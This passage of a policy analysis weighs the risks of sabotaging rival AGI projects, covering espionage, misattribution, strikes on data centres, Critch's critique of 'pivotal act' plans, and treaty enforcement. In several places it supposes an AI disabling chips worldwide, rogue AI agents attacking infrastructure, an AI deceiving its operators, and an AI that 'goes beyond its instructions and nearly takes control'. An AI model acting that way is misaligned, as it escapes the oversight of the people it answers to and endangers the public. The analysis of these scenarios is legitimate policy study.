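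These exercises can't show that the beliefs caused the recommendations, because someone who already favours confronting China may find it easy to believe that AGI will be decisive. A controlled experiment could separate these explanations. *Algorithmic Stability* reports on the closest one, a set of crisis simulations run in early 2023 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington. The players had at least ten years' experience in national security. The organisers randomly varied how much AI a rival great power had built into its national security system, and this had no observable effect on the players' strategy. But the rival's AI was of the kind armed forces already use, and the rival was not about to gain a superintelligence. The result therefore does not contradict the framework, which predicts strong pressure to attack only when leaders expect a decisive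 shift.

RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* suggests that uncertainty about AGI might strengthen the pressure for preventive action, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger whose size and date they don't know. Sarah Kreps thinks the long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives is the main source of danger, because each side may misjudge what the other has and intends. If she is right, sabotage that delays AGI prolongs that period and makes it more ambiguous, since both sides will hide more. Brundage thinks the speed of the race is the danger, so on his view a delay could help, unless the victim cuts more corners to catch up.

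### Espionage and covert sabotage

Espionage is the lowest rung of the escalation ladder, and governments tolerate a lot of it. A government that catches a spy usually expels diplomats, prosecutes somebody and tightens security. A failed attempt to spy on an AI laboratory would normally provoke the same response.

A declared policy of sabotage makes spying more provocative. An intruder in a laboratory's network might be there to measure its progress, copy its models or prepare an attack, and the laboratory often can't tell which. If the intruder's government has published an escalation ladder on which espionage comes just before sabotage, the laboratory has good reason to assume the intruder is preparing an attack. This is a drawback of the openness that MAIM's advocates recommend, though openness may also prevent other misunderstandings.

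Covert sabotage won't provoke retaliation if nobody notices it. Even if the victim notices, secrecy can still help both sides, because a leader who doesn't want a war can play the attack down, as Syria's government did after al-Kibar and Iran's did after Stuxnet. This works only while the public doesn't know, and an AI company may find it hard to keep a serious failure quiet, because customers notice when a service stops and investors ask why a model is late.

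Secrecy also makes sabotage more tempting. Mueller distinguishes three ways to discourage an attack: making it likely to fail, threatening to punish it, and rewarding restraint. Threats have little effect on a covert attacker, who doesn't expect to be punished. Governments may therefore attempt covert sabotage more often than any step higher on the escalation ladder. If each attempt has a 3 per cent chance of starting a serious crisis, and the attempts are independent, twenty attempts have about a 46 per cent chance of starting at least one (1 − 0.97²⁰). MAIM probably needs repeated attempts, since a rival that recovers from one will carry on.

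### When the victim can't tell who did it, or whether anyone did

Complicated systems fail by themselves. If a training run produces a disappointing model, the cause may be bad data, a software error, faulty chips or an enemy, and the developer may never find out which. Suppose 5 per cent of serious failures are sabotage, and investigators find suspicious signs in 80 per cent of the sabotaged cases and 10 per cent of the ordinary ones. When they find such signs, the chance of sabotage is about 30 per cent:

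(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.30

Now suppose a rival has announced that it will sabotage dangerous projects, and that the victim's government therefore thinks, before it looks at any evidence, that 30 per cent of failures are sabotage. The same signs would make it 77 per cent sure that a failure was sabotage. If it overestimated how often the rival sabotages projects, it may retaliate for an accident. The opposite mistake can also hurt the saboteur, because a government that blames its own engineers for real sabotage won't be deterred by it.

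Sabotage that the victim discovers late creates a different problem, because relations between the two governments may have changed in the meantime. They might have agreed to slow down together, with inspectors visiting both sides' laboratories, by the time engineers find evidence of an operation that began two years earlier. The victim would then wonder which of its other failures were attacks and whether the saboteur has stopped. Its own people may also have been using the damaged system. If a developer sells a secretly degraded model and it causes an accident, the saboteur will get the blame for the accident too.

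The victim may also blame the wrong party. The Republic of Agora (2025) carries a report on several games about major cyberattacks, in which uncertainty about the attacker's identity made the players slower and more tentative. In the game about Russia, one private security firm was highly confident that the Russian government was responsible, another blamed activists, and the American intelligence agency that would normally settle the question had not reached a conclusion. This doubt restrained most of the players, but because the attack was severe, some were willing to accuse Russia publicly and begin retaliating anyway. If a government thinks a country is 60 per cent likely to be responsible, retaliating against that country means a 40 per cent chance of attacking an innocent one.

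The clearest evidence on misattribution comes from another RAND exercise, described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). RAND ran it four times from spring 2025, with about fifty people in total playing the president's national security advisers. Seven were current or former senior American officials, ten had worked or were working for the government in other roles, and the rest were analysts. In the first part, a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupts much of the United States. Similar attacks are reported around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible.

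In every run the players tried to work out who had done it, and the response they wanted depended on the answer:

- If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war. They wanted an assertive response that would pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait.
- If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China.
- If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading.

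The players saw that they could not combine these responses, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help. In the second part, set a week later, they learned that AI agents acting on their own were responsible. A government that had mobilised against China would have spent that week confronting the country whose help it now needed.

If a laboratory's AI carried out a unilateral pivotal act by disabling chips around the world, governments would see machines failing in many countries, with no obvious culprit. Even if the laboratory had no connection to its own government, other governments would not know that, and some would suspect a rival state. A pivotal act could therefore start a war between two countries that had nothing to do with it, even if every operator involved meant well.

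The players also named responses that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military systems and isolating data centres that might be compromised. A government could take these steps without retaliating against anybody, but if a pivotal act were in progress, they might cut the AI off from its operators or leave its work half finished.

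The exercise is good evidence that attribution would dominate the discussion in a real crisis, but weaker evidence of what any government would finally do. Its scenario was far more violent than covert sabotage of a training run would be, all the players advised the American side, and two-thirds of them were analysts.

### Overt cyberattack

An overt cyberattack reveals who is responsible, but a planner might still prefer it to bombing because people seem to react less strongly to damage done through computers. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested this in *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), a survey experiment that asked Americans how the United States should respond to imaginary attacks carried out by different means. People were less willing to retaliate with military force after a cyberattack, even when it did comparable damage. If leaders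 think the same way, a government can attempt sabotage through computers without the victim treating it as the start of a war.

Leaders may not think the same way, and survey respondents are not frightened or angry as people in a real crisis would be. The record of actual cyberattacks is consistent with the survey, since Iran's later attacks on Saudi Aramco and American banks stayed within cyberspace. But Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, finds that publicly known cyber operations have mostly fallen short of what strategists expected, so most of the retaliation we know about followed attacks that achieved relatively little. An attack that stopped a superintelligence project would be much more damaging, and the mild reactions of the past may be a poor guide to how its victim would respond.

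Sulmeyer argues that the main limit on cyber operations so far has been a shortage of experts, which AI will ease. Attacks may therefore become more damaging just as AI projects become the most important targets. The players in the "Robot Insurgency" exercise faced a cyberattack, which they considered an act of war if China was behind it. Twenty-six people had died and the players expected more attacks, which probably mattered more to them than the weapon being software.

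Of the failures a victim notices, an overt cyberattack that breaks nothing is probably the least dangerous after failed espionage. The victim has lost little, so it can show restraint, and it can respond with a cyberattack of its own. A partly successful attack is riskier if the damage spreads. Because the same data centres serve AI laboratories, hospitals and banks, an attack on a training run could harm people the attacker never considered, and their government would take that harm into account when choosing its response.

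Jacob Stokes, a former White House official now at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, also considers cyberattack less escalatory than bombing. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* that, according to Stokes, a state that has fallen behind could try to sabotage the leader's AGI by physical infiltration or cyberattack, and that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". He thinks bombing would cross a major threshold that the United States and China have never crossed with each other.

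His judgement about cyberattacks is plausible for a victim whose AI is still ordinary, but the victim he describes already has AGI. That victim would probably be better than any earlier one at tracing an intrusion, and it might be able to retaliate in ways nobody has seen before. Even the milder forms of sabotage may therefore be riskier if a state waits to try them until its rival has AGI.

### Bombing a data centre

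Stokes's remarks belong to a larger study, CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, published on 27 August 2026. It recommends that the United States run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. It also recommends diplomatic channels with China on AI, and says that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. At an online event, Stokes urged the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and other parts of the American government to start working out what evidence would justify extreme measures, such as military strikes on Chinese data centres.

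The Global Times, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper, replied that talk of using armed force against civilian infrastructure was "indistinguishable from terrorism" and emphasised that both countries have nuclear weapons. It also pointed to the think tank's closeness to the American government (Kurt Campbell, one of its founders, later coordinated policy on the region in the White House) and suggested that such ideas could one day become official policy. It acknowledged that Stokes had himself warned of severe tensions and military escalation.

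The *Global Times* reply shows how Chinese newspapers would probably describe an attack to the public, but not what China's government would do after one, because the paper often takes a harsher tone than Chinese diplomats do. Still, a leader whose public believes that foreigners have committed terrorism will find restraint harder. The reply was to a think tank that had only recommended an exercise, which suggests that the preparatory steps MAIM recommends, such as discussing in public what would provoke an attack, may also look like aggression.

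Whether data centres are civilian targets will be hard to settle. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that the civilian and military uses of AI are deeply integrated and often functionally identical. They raise this as a problem for arms control, but it also affects retaliation, because the attacker and the victim can sincerely disagree about whether a strike was an attack on a weapons programme or on civilians.

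Iran fired on commercial data centres, including Amazon's, during the war of 2026. The strikes weaken the claim that such attacks are unthinkable, but they are weak evidence of how a government would respond to an attack in peacetime. The United States and Israel were already bombing Iran, so nobody can separate their response to these strikes from the rest of the war. The sites were also in neighbouring Gulf countries, and Iran was not trying to stop an AI project. The strikes show that a government at war may target data centres along with military bases and shipping. If a government bombs a rival's data centres, it should expect the rival to treat its data centres, and those of its allies, as fair targets.

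The number of targets makes a complete strike unlikely. If Mazarr is right that neither the United States nor China could hit the other's hundreds of AI-related sites without nuclear weapons, a planner has to choose between a conventional strike that will probably be partial and a nuclear attack, which would itself be a catastrophe. A conventional strike is more likely to be complete if the most dangerous project depends on a handful of sites, but a government that expects an attack has a strong reason to spread the project across more of them.

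Burdette and Demelash recommend this kind of protection. In a passage Clark quotes, they want states to invest in "dispersed, hardened, and redundant data centers", so that an attack takes more effort and achieves less. This should make attacks rarer, but any attack is then more likely to be partial, and a government desperate enough to attack a well-protected rival may be willing to use more extreme means. Protection reduces the total risk only if the lower chance of an attack outweighs the greater harm from the attacks that still happen.

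### Why half a strike can be worse than none

A strike on data centres doesn't destroy the victim's missiles, submarines or cyber units, so even a complete strike leaves the victim able to retaliate at once. A partial strike also leaves the victim with an AI project it can use to get stronger, and the victim now has a much better reason to use its strength against the attacker.

The table below uses invented figures to compare three outcomes for the attacker. Higher numbers mean more harm.

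| | No attack | Partial strike | Complete strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the rival still gets superintelligence first | 50% | 40% | 5% |
| Harm to the attacker if it does | 40 | 80 | 80 |
| Expected harm from the rival's superintelligence | 20 | 32 | 4 |
| Expected harm from retaliation with existing weapons | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 20 | 47 | 19 |

The partial strike lowers the rival's chance of winning the race but more than doubles the expected harm, because it makes the rival hostile and provokes retaliation. The complete strike almost eliminates the danger it was meant to remove, but is only slightly better than doing nothing.

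These results depend mainly on how hostile the rival would have been without an attack. If it would have used superintelligence to do 80 units of harm anyway, the expected harm is 40 from doing nothing and 47 from the partial strike. If retaliation would also be weak, doing 5 units of harm instead of 15, the expected harm from the partial strike falls to 37, less than from doing nothing. From Israel's point of view, Saddam Hussein's Iraq in 1981 was close to this case, since it was already an enemy and was busy fighting Iran. A government that is wary of its rival but still trades and negotiates with it is much further from this case and has more to lose by attacking.

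The victim may also expect a second strike. Smith and colleagues found that players worried about further attacks in all four runs of the "Robot Insurgency" exercise. This uncertainty pushed players towards more aggressive responses and preventive action, even when that action would itself be disruptive. A victim of a partial strike would have good reason for the same fear. The attacker has already faced many of the consequences of attacking, such as foreign condemnation and the risk of war, so a second strike has fewer downsides than the first. If it has far fewer, even an attacker who barely decided to strike once will readily strike again. The victim can work this out, and may decide to hit the attacker's airfields or command systems before the second strike arrives.

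The political scientist James Fearon argues that even AGI would not make a disarming first strike reliable. Nobody could test such an attack under real conditions, and the defender can use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect them from networks and deliver them by other means. He also argues that AGI would not provide a perfect defence. If he is right, a nuclear-armed state could always retaliate against a strike on its AI projects, however complete the strike.

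The same argument also weakens the case for attacking. If a country that loses the AI race keeps a working nuclear deterrent, losing does not leave it at the winner's mercy, and L in the earlier inequality is much smaller. Fearon's argument would therefore reassure a government that was falling behind, if it believed him. Governments that don't believe him are the most likely to strike, and if Fearon is right, the rivals they strike could still destroy them.

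Nuclear weapons might also restrain the victim, since the attacker has them too. The victim would then look for ways to hurt the attacker short of nuclear war. It could choose targets other than AI projects, including targets outside the attacker's territory. The American players who suspected China thought at once about Taiwan. Iran's conflict with the United States has already drawn in Qatar, Bahrain and Kuwait. Countries that had no say in the original attack would face part of the retaliation, and the attacker needs the cooperation of many of them.

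## Judging the loss of trust and legitimacy

Unlike retaliation, which follows an attack, a loss of trust can begin as soon as people learn what a group intends, so a plan can do damage even if nobody carries it out. Part of the damage is to the planners' legitimacy, meaning the acceptance by governments, other developers and the public that they are entitled to act as they do. No leading laboratory has publicly adopted a pivotal act as its plan, so claims about the likely reaction rest mostly on argument rather than observation.

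### How an intention does harm

The fullest version of the argument is AI researcher Andrew Critch's *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022). Critch considers an institution that plans to use AGI to shut down every other AGI project by force. His definition of force covers violating, or threatening to violate, private property or public norms of communication. It includes hacking a competitor's computers and flooding the media with AI-written campaigns to get a competitor closed down.

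Put in order, his argument goes like this:

1. The laboratory has to hire people who will accept a hostile stance towards the rest of the world.
2. These people distrust neighbouring institutions, which then stop cooperating with the laboratory.
3. As the laboratory grows, employees who question the plan start to look like outsiders, and colleagues suspect one another of planning to defect.
4. Some employees leave, and competitors learn that the laboratory is willing to destroy their property.
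5. The competitors fear losing any say over the future. They also fear for their own safety, since an operation against their hardware could go wrong and hurt them. They race harder and take more risks.
6. If the laboratory does get a powerful AI, its employees feel pressure to use it before anyone can stop them, and they act rashly.

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch adds that competitors may try to carry out a pivotal act of their own first. He also thinks the head of a laboratory planning such an act would have reason to fear the staff, because an employee willing to break the law for the greater good might steal a copy of the AI and use it against the laboratory.

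If a company planned to disable hardware in other countries, those countries would probably hold its home government responsible, so that government might seize the company before it could act. A company that expected this would have a reason to hide its work or hurry, and doing either would make it look more dangerous.

*Claim: Credible plans for a "pivotal act" may drive AI race dynamics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, models the racing argument as a simple game, though its author warns that they did not check the results carefully. Two equally capable developers each decide whether to race. A catastrophe is worth −1 to both, and the status quo is worth 0. Building the first friendly AI is worth u₁, and seeing the other developer build it is worth a smaller amount, u₂.

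Whether the winner plans to shut the loser down can decide whether a second developer joins a race. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent if one developer races and 30 per cent if both do, and that two racers are equally likely to win. Let a catastrophe be worth −1 and winning without one be worth u₁ = 0.8. If the winner would leave the loser alone, losing without a catastrophe might be worth u₂ = 0.6. When the other developer is racing, staying out is then worth 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.28 and joining is worth 0.7 × 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.19, so the second developer stays out. If the winner plans to shut the loser down, u₂ might be −0.4. Staying out is then worth −0.52 and joining −0.16, so the second developer races, even though this makes a catastrophe more likely.

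Secrecy would avoid this only while it lasted. If each of 200 employees has a 1 per cent chance of revealing the plan in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does so that year is about 87 per cent.

Even talk of pivotal acts may add to the fear. Critch had met at least a dozen people who seriously wanted laboratories to shut down their competitors, and others who joked about it in a way that outsiders could easily take seriously. He wrote the post partly to discourage the jokes.

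Critch thinks humanity should develop the ability to destroy hardware for emergencies, such as an AI that has escaped onto the internet or a country that is building AGI unsafely. But he objects to AGI developers planning to use it themselves, because having an AI invade other people's property is frightening in itself and the AI might be deceiving them. He also thinks they don't need to act alone. Long before AGI, he expects, a company will probably develop surprising capabilities that it can show to influential outsiders, who will then help to regulate the technology.

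### Replies to Critch

Readers of *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* on the Effective Altruism Forum mostly accepted that the intention has costs. They mainly objected that the people who want a pivotal act have given up on persuading institutions. Telling them that the job belongs to the United Nations doesn't help if nobody can get the United Nations to care, and as one reader put it, "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. Another reader saw a trade-off between technical and political ability, in which a group with less of one needs more of the other. A group that could build an all-powerful AI in a basement would need no political support, and a sufficiently powerful government would need no special technology, but any realistic strategy needs some of each.

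In the comments on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Yudkowsky replied that Critch's alternative sounds less frightening only because it is vague. Critch had imagined several states and companies each building part of a system that physically shuts down computers running rogue AI. Yudkowsky asked who would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He said he talks about burning all GPUs to be frank about how scary such things are.

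Some commenters on LessWrong argued that even if the intention to carry out a pivotal act causes all the problems Critch describes, the alternatives might be worse, so the choice should depend on which option leaves the world safer overall. That is a fair test, but the harm comes sooner than the benefit and is more likely. A laboratory starts to lose trust as soon as others suspect its intention. It benefits only if it reaches powerful AI first and the act then works. If it has a 10 per cent chance of getting there first and the act then has a 35 per cent chance of working, the laboratory benefits 3.5 per cent of the time but loses trust in nearly every case.

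Events since 2022 have slightly strengthened Critch's argument. About a year later, one reader partly conceded it because governments had moved marginally closer to stopping work on AI capabilities, although a ban still looked unlikely.

A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum also objected to Critch's use of the word "legitimate". The reader argued that calling a medical test illegitimate blurs together the claims that it doesn't work, that it is dangerous and that a regulator hasn't approved it. Critch agreed and replaced the word with a reference to "consensual actors". Calling a plan illegitimate is likewise of little use in judging it until someone specifies whose consent is missing and what those people would do about it.

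### After an attempt fails

After a failed pivotal act, competitors and governments would know, rather than suspect, that the laboratory was willing to attack them, and they would probably wonder which other laboratories had similar plans. If the laboratory had justified its attack by the risk of extinction, politicians might also find it easier to dismiss other people who warned about that risk.

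The worst failure short of disaster is an AI that goes beyond its instructions and nearly takes control before somebody stops it. Participants in LessWrong discussions disagree about whether governments that saw this would halt AI development or build their own AI.

The hopeful view is that a scare on this scale would persuade governments to stop. One participant claimed that governments have only slowed a technology as much as alignment would require after it killed enormous numbers of people. If so, a near-takeover might provide the same shock.

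Another participant thought governments would probably try to develop AGI themselves, even if they understood the danger, because each would suspect that others were rushing ahead and think it could do better. Governments that didn't understand the danger would be even more likely to go ahead. This participant put the chance of a lasting halt much lower than 50 per cent, and probably below 10 per cent. On this view, people who expect a halt are imagining themselves in charge of China and assuming that China's leaders would react the same way.

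Both answers are conjecture, since nothing like this has happened. The RAND exercise about a cyberattack on Los Angeles slightly supports the hopeful answer, because the players wanted to cooperate with China if a rogue AI was responsible. But they were discussing how to contain an emergency, and agreeing to give up AGI afterwards would be much harder. If five governments could each build AGI, and each had an independent 70 per cent chance of stopping, the chance that all five stopped would be about 17 per cent.

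Governments' reactions would probably depend heavily on what they concluded about the cause. If the AI had disobeyed its operators, every government would have some reason to fear building one. If it had obeyed them and simply failed to finish, governments would have watched a small company nearly disarm its competitors with a new weapon, and many would want that weapon. A halt could therefore be less likely after a failed pivotal act by an obedient AI than after a failed takeover by a disobedient one.

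### When states may use force

Unlike a private laboratory, a state that sabotages a rival can claim self-defence, because the relevant law concerns states. The United Nations Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another, with two exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force, and a state may defend itself "if an armed attack occurs".

Many governments and lawyers think a state may also act just before an attack lands. They usually cite the case of the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that was supplying rebels in Canada when British forces destroyed it in 1837. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote that such an action was justified only if the need for self-defence was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Other lawyers read the Charter more strictly and reject even this exception.

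A preventive attack fails Webster's test almost by definition, since the attacker has time to deliberate and the rival doesn't yet have the capability. Most governments also reject preventive attack because, if fear of a rival's future strength were enough to justify it, nearly every rising power would be a lawful target. In 2002 the American government argued that the concept of imminent threat had to be adapted to terrorists and weapons of mass destruction, because waiting for visible preparations could mean waiting too long. A panel appointed by the UN secretary-general answered in 2004 that a state with good evidence of a more distant threat should take it to the Security Council. The Council had condemned Israel's strike on Osirak in 1981, although Israel claimed self-defence.

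This law fits AI badly. Training a model isn't an armed attack, and nobody may be able to identify the last moment when a rival could still be stopped. Taking the evidence to the Security Council won't help against the United States or China, since each can veto a resolution. MAIM's advocates can fairly argue that a test designed for troops and ships might forbid action until it was too late, and their opponents can argue just as fairly that a danger nobody can see approaching is a very poor ground for starting a war.

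The form of the sabotage also matters, because many governments treat a cyberattack as force if its effects resemble those of a physical attack. Bombing a data centre is plainly a use of force, while quietly spoiling a training run probably isn't, though it could still be unlawful interference in another country's affairs. The International Court of Justice said in a 1996 opinion that threatening force is unlawful if using it in the same circumstances would be, so a published escalation ladder with missile strikes near the top might be unlawful from the day a government adopts it.

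Governments sometimes accept an unlawful attack, or at least don't punish it. An independent commission called NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999 illegal but legitimate, and few leaders condemned Israel for bombing Syria's reactor in 2007. Breaking the law makes the consequences worse for the attacker, but how much worse depends on who feared the target.

### Who is the aggressor under MAIM?

Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, criticised MAIM soon after its publication in 2025. They called the threat to sabotage a rival's AI "unilateral and coercive". As Mazarr later summarised their case, each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, and because nobody could tell when the critical moment had come, the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War by making it policy to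 strike first.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression". In their view, the coercive act is the attempt to gain total dominance through superintelligence, and a state that threatens to sabotage that attempt is trying to preserve a balance of power. They argue that the threat is proportionate because the rival is seeking complete power and might escape the nuclear deterrence that protects everyone else. They add that even the rival's allies would have reason to fear fully automated AI research, since a loss of control would endanger them too.

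The two sides are partly answering different questions. Threatening a rival can be coercive and still be justified, as a police officer's threat to arrest someone is. The justification depends on whether building superintelligence is itself an attack on others, and neither side can yet establish the facts needed to decide that. If sole possession would let a state dominate everyone within months, Hendrycks and Khoja have a strong case. If superintelligence emerges gradually, as Mazarr expects, the saboteur would be attacking an ordinary competitor. In RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), a podcast interview, David Frelinger says that countries risk frightening themselves about what AGI will bring.

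Both sides can also argue self-defence. An American laboratory can say it is racing because China might otherwise dominate the United States, and China can say it is sabotaging the laboratory because the United States might otherwise dominate China. The mutual sabotage in Root's models supports Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that the race produces conflict with or without MAIM, but outsiders cannot tell from it who started the conflict.

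The saboteur would have to use secret intelligence to persuade those outsiders that the project was dangerous. This would be harder if the sabotage failed, because the victim would still control the site. If the project turned out to be harmless, the saboteur would be in the position of the United States after it invaded Iraq in 2003 and found no stockpiles of banned weapons, and fewer governments would believe its next warning. Even a harmless project would have good reason to harden its sites and refuse inspection after being sabotaged, so the victim's defiance wouldn't prove hostile intentions, contrary to what Hendrycks and Khoja expect.

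Mazarr proposes the opposite policy, in which the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He admits that they trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem.

### The Time article of 2023

In March 2023 a widely signed open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Yudkowsky explained in *Time* that he did not sign it because he thought it asked for too little. He called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, including those by governments and their militaries, with compute ceilings that governments would lower as algorithms improved. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement was building a large GPU cluster, the members should be willing to destroy the cluster by airstrike. He also wrote that they should fear a war between nations less than a violation of the moratorium,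 and accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

The airstrike got much of the attention. Many readers took Yudkowsky to be calling for nuclear strikes, or for private violence against AI companies. He answered that he meant conventional force, used by states to enforce an agreement, and that he had mentioned force openly because laws depend on it. People at a White House briefing laughed when a Fox News reporter said that an expert was predicting that everyone on Earth would die. Through the article, far more people also learned of the idea of an enforced halt than had ever heard of a pivotal act.

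Two years later TIME also published an essay on MAIM, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which warns that rivals of a country close to superintelligence "might turn to threatening sabotage rather than cede power". In the essay, governments would make this threat in their own interest. Yudkowsky had asked them to make it for everybody's sake, which may be partly why his version sounded more extreme, even though he wanted an agreement first.

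### Enforcement by treaty and unilateral attack

A strike on a data centre does the same damage whether one government orders it or fifty do, but a treaty changes what happens beforehand. Its members agree on the rule before anyone breaks it. They can also agree on milder penalties to try first, and let inspectors judge the evidence. A government that violates the treaty has accepted the rule, so it can't easily claim that a strike came without warning.

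Yudkowsky's example lacks part of this protection because the country he describes is outside the agreement, and a treaty generally binds only the states that join it. Unless the Security Council authorised the strike, it would have a legal status close to that of a unilateral attack, however many members took part. The members could still point to a public rule that they apply to themselves, which would make their strike easier to defend than one by a country racing to build the same thing.

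Wide agreement on a pivotal act would be hard to get. One LessWrong participant can hardly imagine the agencies of one government agreeing to an act that relies on superhuman enforcement tools, let alone the United States and the European Union agreeing to it, and so counts any such act as unilateral, even if a government carries it out.

Failure costs the two kinds of attacker different things:

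| What goes wrong | Unilateral attack | Enforcement by treaty |
|---|---|---|
| The strike does little damage | The attacker loses the trust of countries whose agreement it may later need | Members doubt that the treaty can stop anyone, and may restart their own projects |
| The project turns out to be harmless | The attacker looks like the aggressor | The inspectors lose credibility, and members may refuse to act next time |
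| Partners disagree about striking | The attacker acts alone and its allies distance themselves | The violator keeps working while the members argue |

A treaty may have more to lose from a weak strike than a lone attacker does. A lone attacker usually has no system of restraint to damage, while a treaty may be holding back a dozen countries, each of which complies partly because it expects the others to. But treaty members can recover in ways a lone attacker can't, such as by jointly cutting off the violator's chips or sending inspectors to confirm what survived. A second strike would also look less like the start of a wider war if many countries had publicly limited its purpose.

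Treaties may also become harder to enforce just when they matter most. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* describes a model in which two states first choose how closely to supervise their own AI industries, and then repeatedly choose whether to comply, cheat secretly or race openly until AGI arrives. A state that can't see what its own companies are doing can't prove to a rival that it is complying. As both states come to believe that AGI is near, little time remains to punish cheating.

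For example, suppose a state would gain 20 from cheating, the other members have a 60 per cent chance of detecting it, and punishment would reduce that gain by 5 a year until AGI arrives. If AGI is ten years away, the expected punishment is 0.6 × 50 = 30, which is enough to deter cheating. If AGI is two years away, it is only 6, which is not enough. Sanctions and lost trade would no longer deter anyone, so the members would have to rely more on physically stopping the project. RAND suggests preparing penalties that would still apply after AGI arrives, but a state that expects to dominate the world by then may not take them seriously.

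## Weighing the outcomes against not acting

An attempt is worth making only if it beats the best available alternative, and to compare the two a planner has to put the earlier estimates on one scale. Let F be the value of full success, P the value of a partial attempt and N the value of not acting. If the attempt fully succeeds with probability p and otherwise ends up partial, it is worth pF + (1 − p)P on average. That is more than N when

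p > (N − P) / (F − P)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. Here it is for F = 100 and P = 10:

| Value of not acting (N) | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| 15 | about 6% |
| 40 | 33% |
| 70 | 67% |

These values are illustrative, as are all the others in this section. Nobody has measured any of them.

The rule is easier to remember as a bet. With N = 40, the planner loses 30 if the attempt is partial and gains 60 if it succeeds, so a one-in-three chance of success is enough. With N = 70, the planner loses 60 or gains 30, and needs a two-in-three chance.

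The earlier example of five independent 80 per cent conditions gave about a 33 per cent chance of full success. That is almost break-even if N = 40, far too low if N = 70 and easily high enough if N = 15. Two people can therefore agree on the plan's chance of success and the harm a partial attempt would do, yet reach opposite verdicts because they expect different outcomes from not acting. For Yudkowsky N is close to zero, while for Mazarr, who expects a gradual transition, it is much higher.

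If P is at least as large as N, the break-even probability is zero or less. The plan is not all-or-nothing, because even an attempt that is sure to fall short is at least as good as not acting. Someone could reach this conclusion by thinking the default outcome is so disastrous that hardly anything could be worse, or by thinking, as Hendrycks and Khoja do, that partial attempts do some good.

Hendrycks and Khoja also think N is fairly low. In their view, escalation is unavoidable if states are rational and nobody arranges cooperation, and a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war once it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. But a partial attack's benefits make P at least N only if they outweigh the retaliation and faster racing that the attack provokes, and most of MAIM's critics think they would not.

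F, the value of full success, deserves more doubt than it usually gets. Arbital's *Pivotal act* points out that the fifty sped-up researchers in its example would still have to solve alignment after the act, and might fail. If F is 80 instead of 100, the break-even probability rises from 33 to 43 per cent when N = 40, and from 67 to 86 per cent when N = 70.

### What not acting includes

Not acting means not attempting this particular plan, so N should be the value of the best alternative. Arbital compares its example with a default in which the researchers are in an equal-speed arms race with the rest of the world. A planner who uses that bleak default leaves out every alternative except racing.

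Suppose racing on is worth 15, a treaty is worth 80, and the chance of getting a treaty is 30 per cent. Then N is 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 15, or about 35, and the break-even probability rises from 6 to 27 per cent. If the attempt would also ruin the chance of a treaty, P has to reflect that.

People disagree about how good the alternatives are. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that each choose to race towards superintelligence or pause, and calculates the cost thresholds at which each combination of choices suits both. It argues that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium. The mutual promises of restraint that Mazarr proposes are another possible alternative. But a commenter on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* suggests, as an extreme reading of the dispute between Critch and Yudkowsky, that every practical route to a good outcome may include something that mainstream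 politics won't currently discuss. If that is right, an alternative that looks moderate is probably incomplete, and planners who rely on it are overestimating N.

Delaney compares three scenarios for MAIM. In the first, sabotage leads to a nuclear war. In the second, it leads to a negotiated joint slowdown, whose value is the chance of solving alignment with the extra time multiplied by the value of a future that the United States and China share. In the third, China doesn't sabotage anything, and the value is the chance of solving alignment in a hurry multiplied by the value of a future that the United States dominates.

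He gives no figures, so the ones here are only illustrative. Suppose a war is worth 10 and a failure to solve alignment is worth 0. If the slowdown has a 70 per cent chance of solving alignment and a shared future is worth 80, the slowdown is worth 56. If the race has a 40 per cent chance and an American future is worth 100, the race is worth 40. Sabotage is then better than not acting if its chance of ending in a slowdown instead of a war is above 30/46, or about 65 per cent. If the race had a 60 per cent chance of solving alignment, it would be worth 60, and sabotage would be worse even if it were certain to end in a slowdown. So a person's view of MAIM may depend more on how hard they think alignment is than on anything about data centres or missiles.

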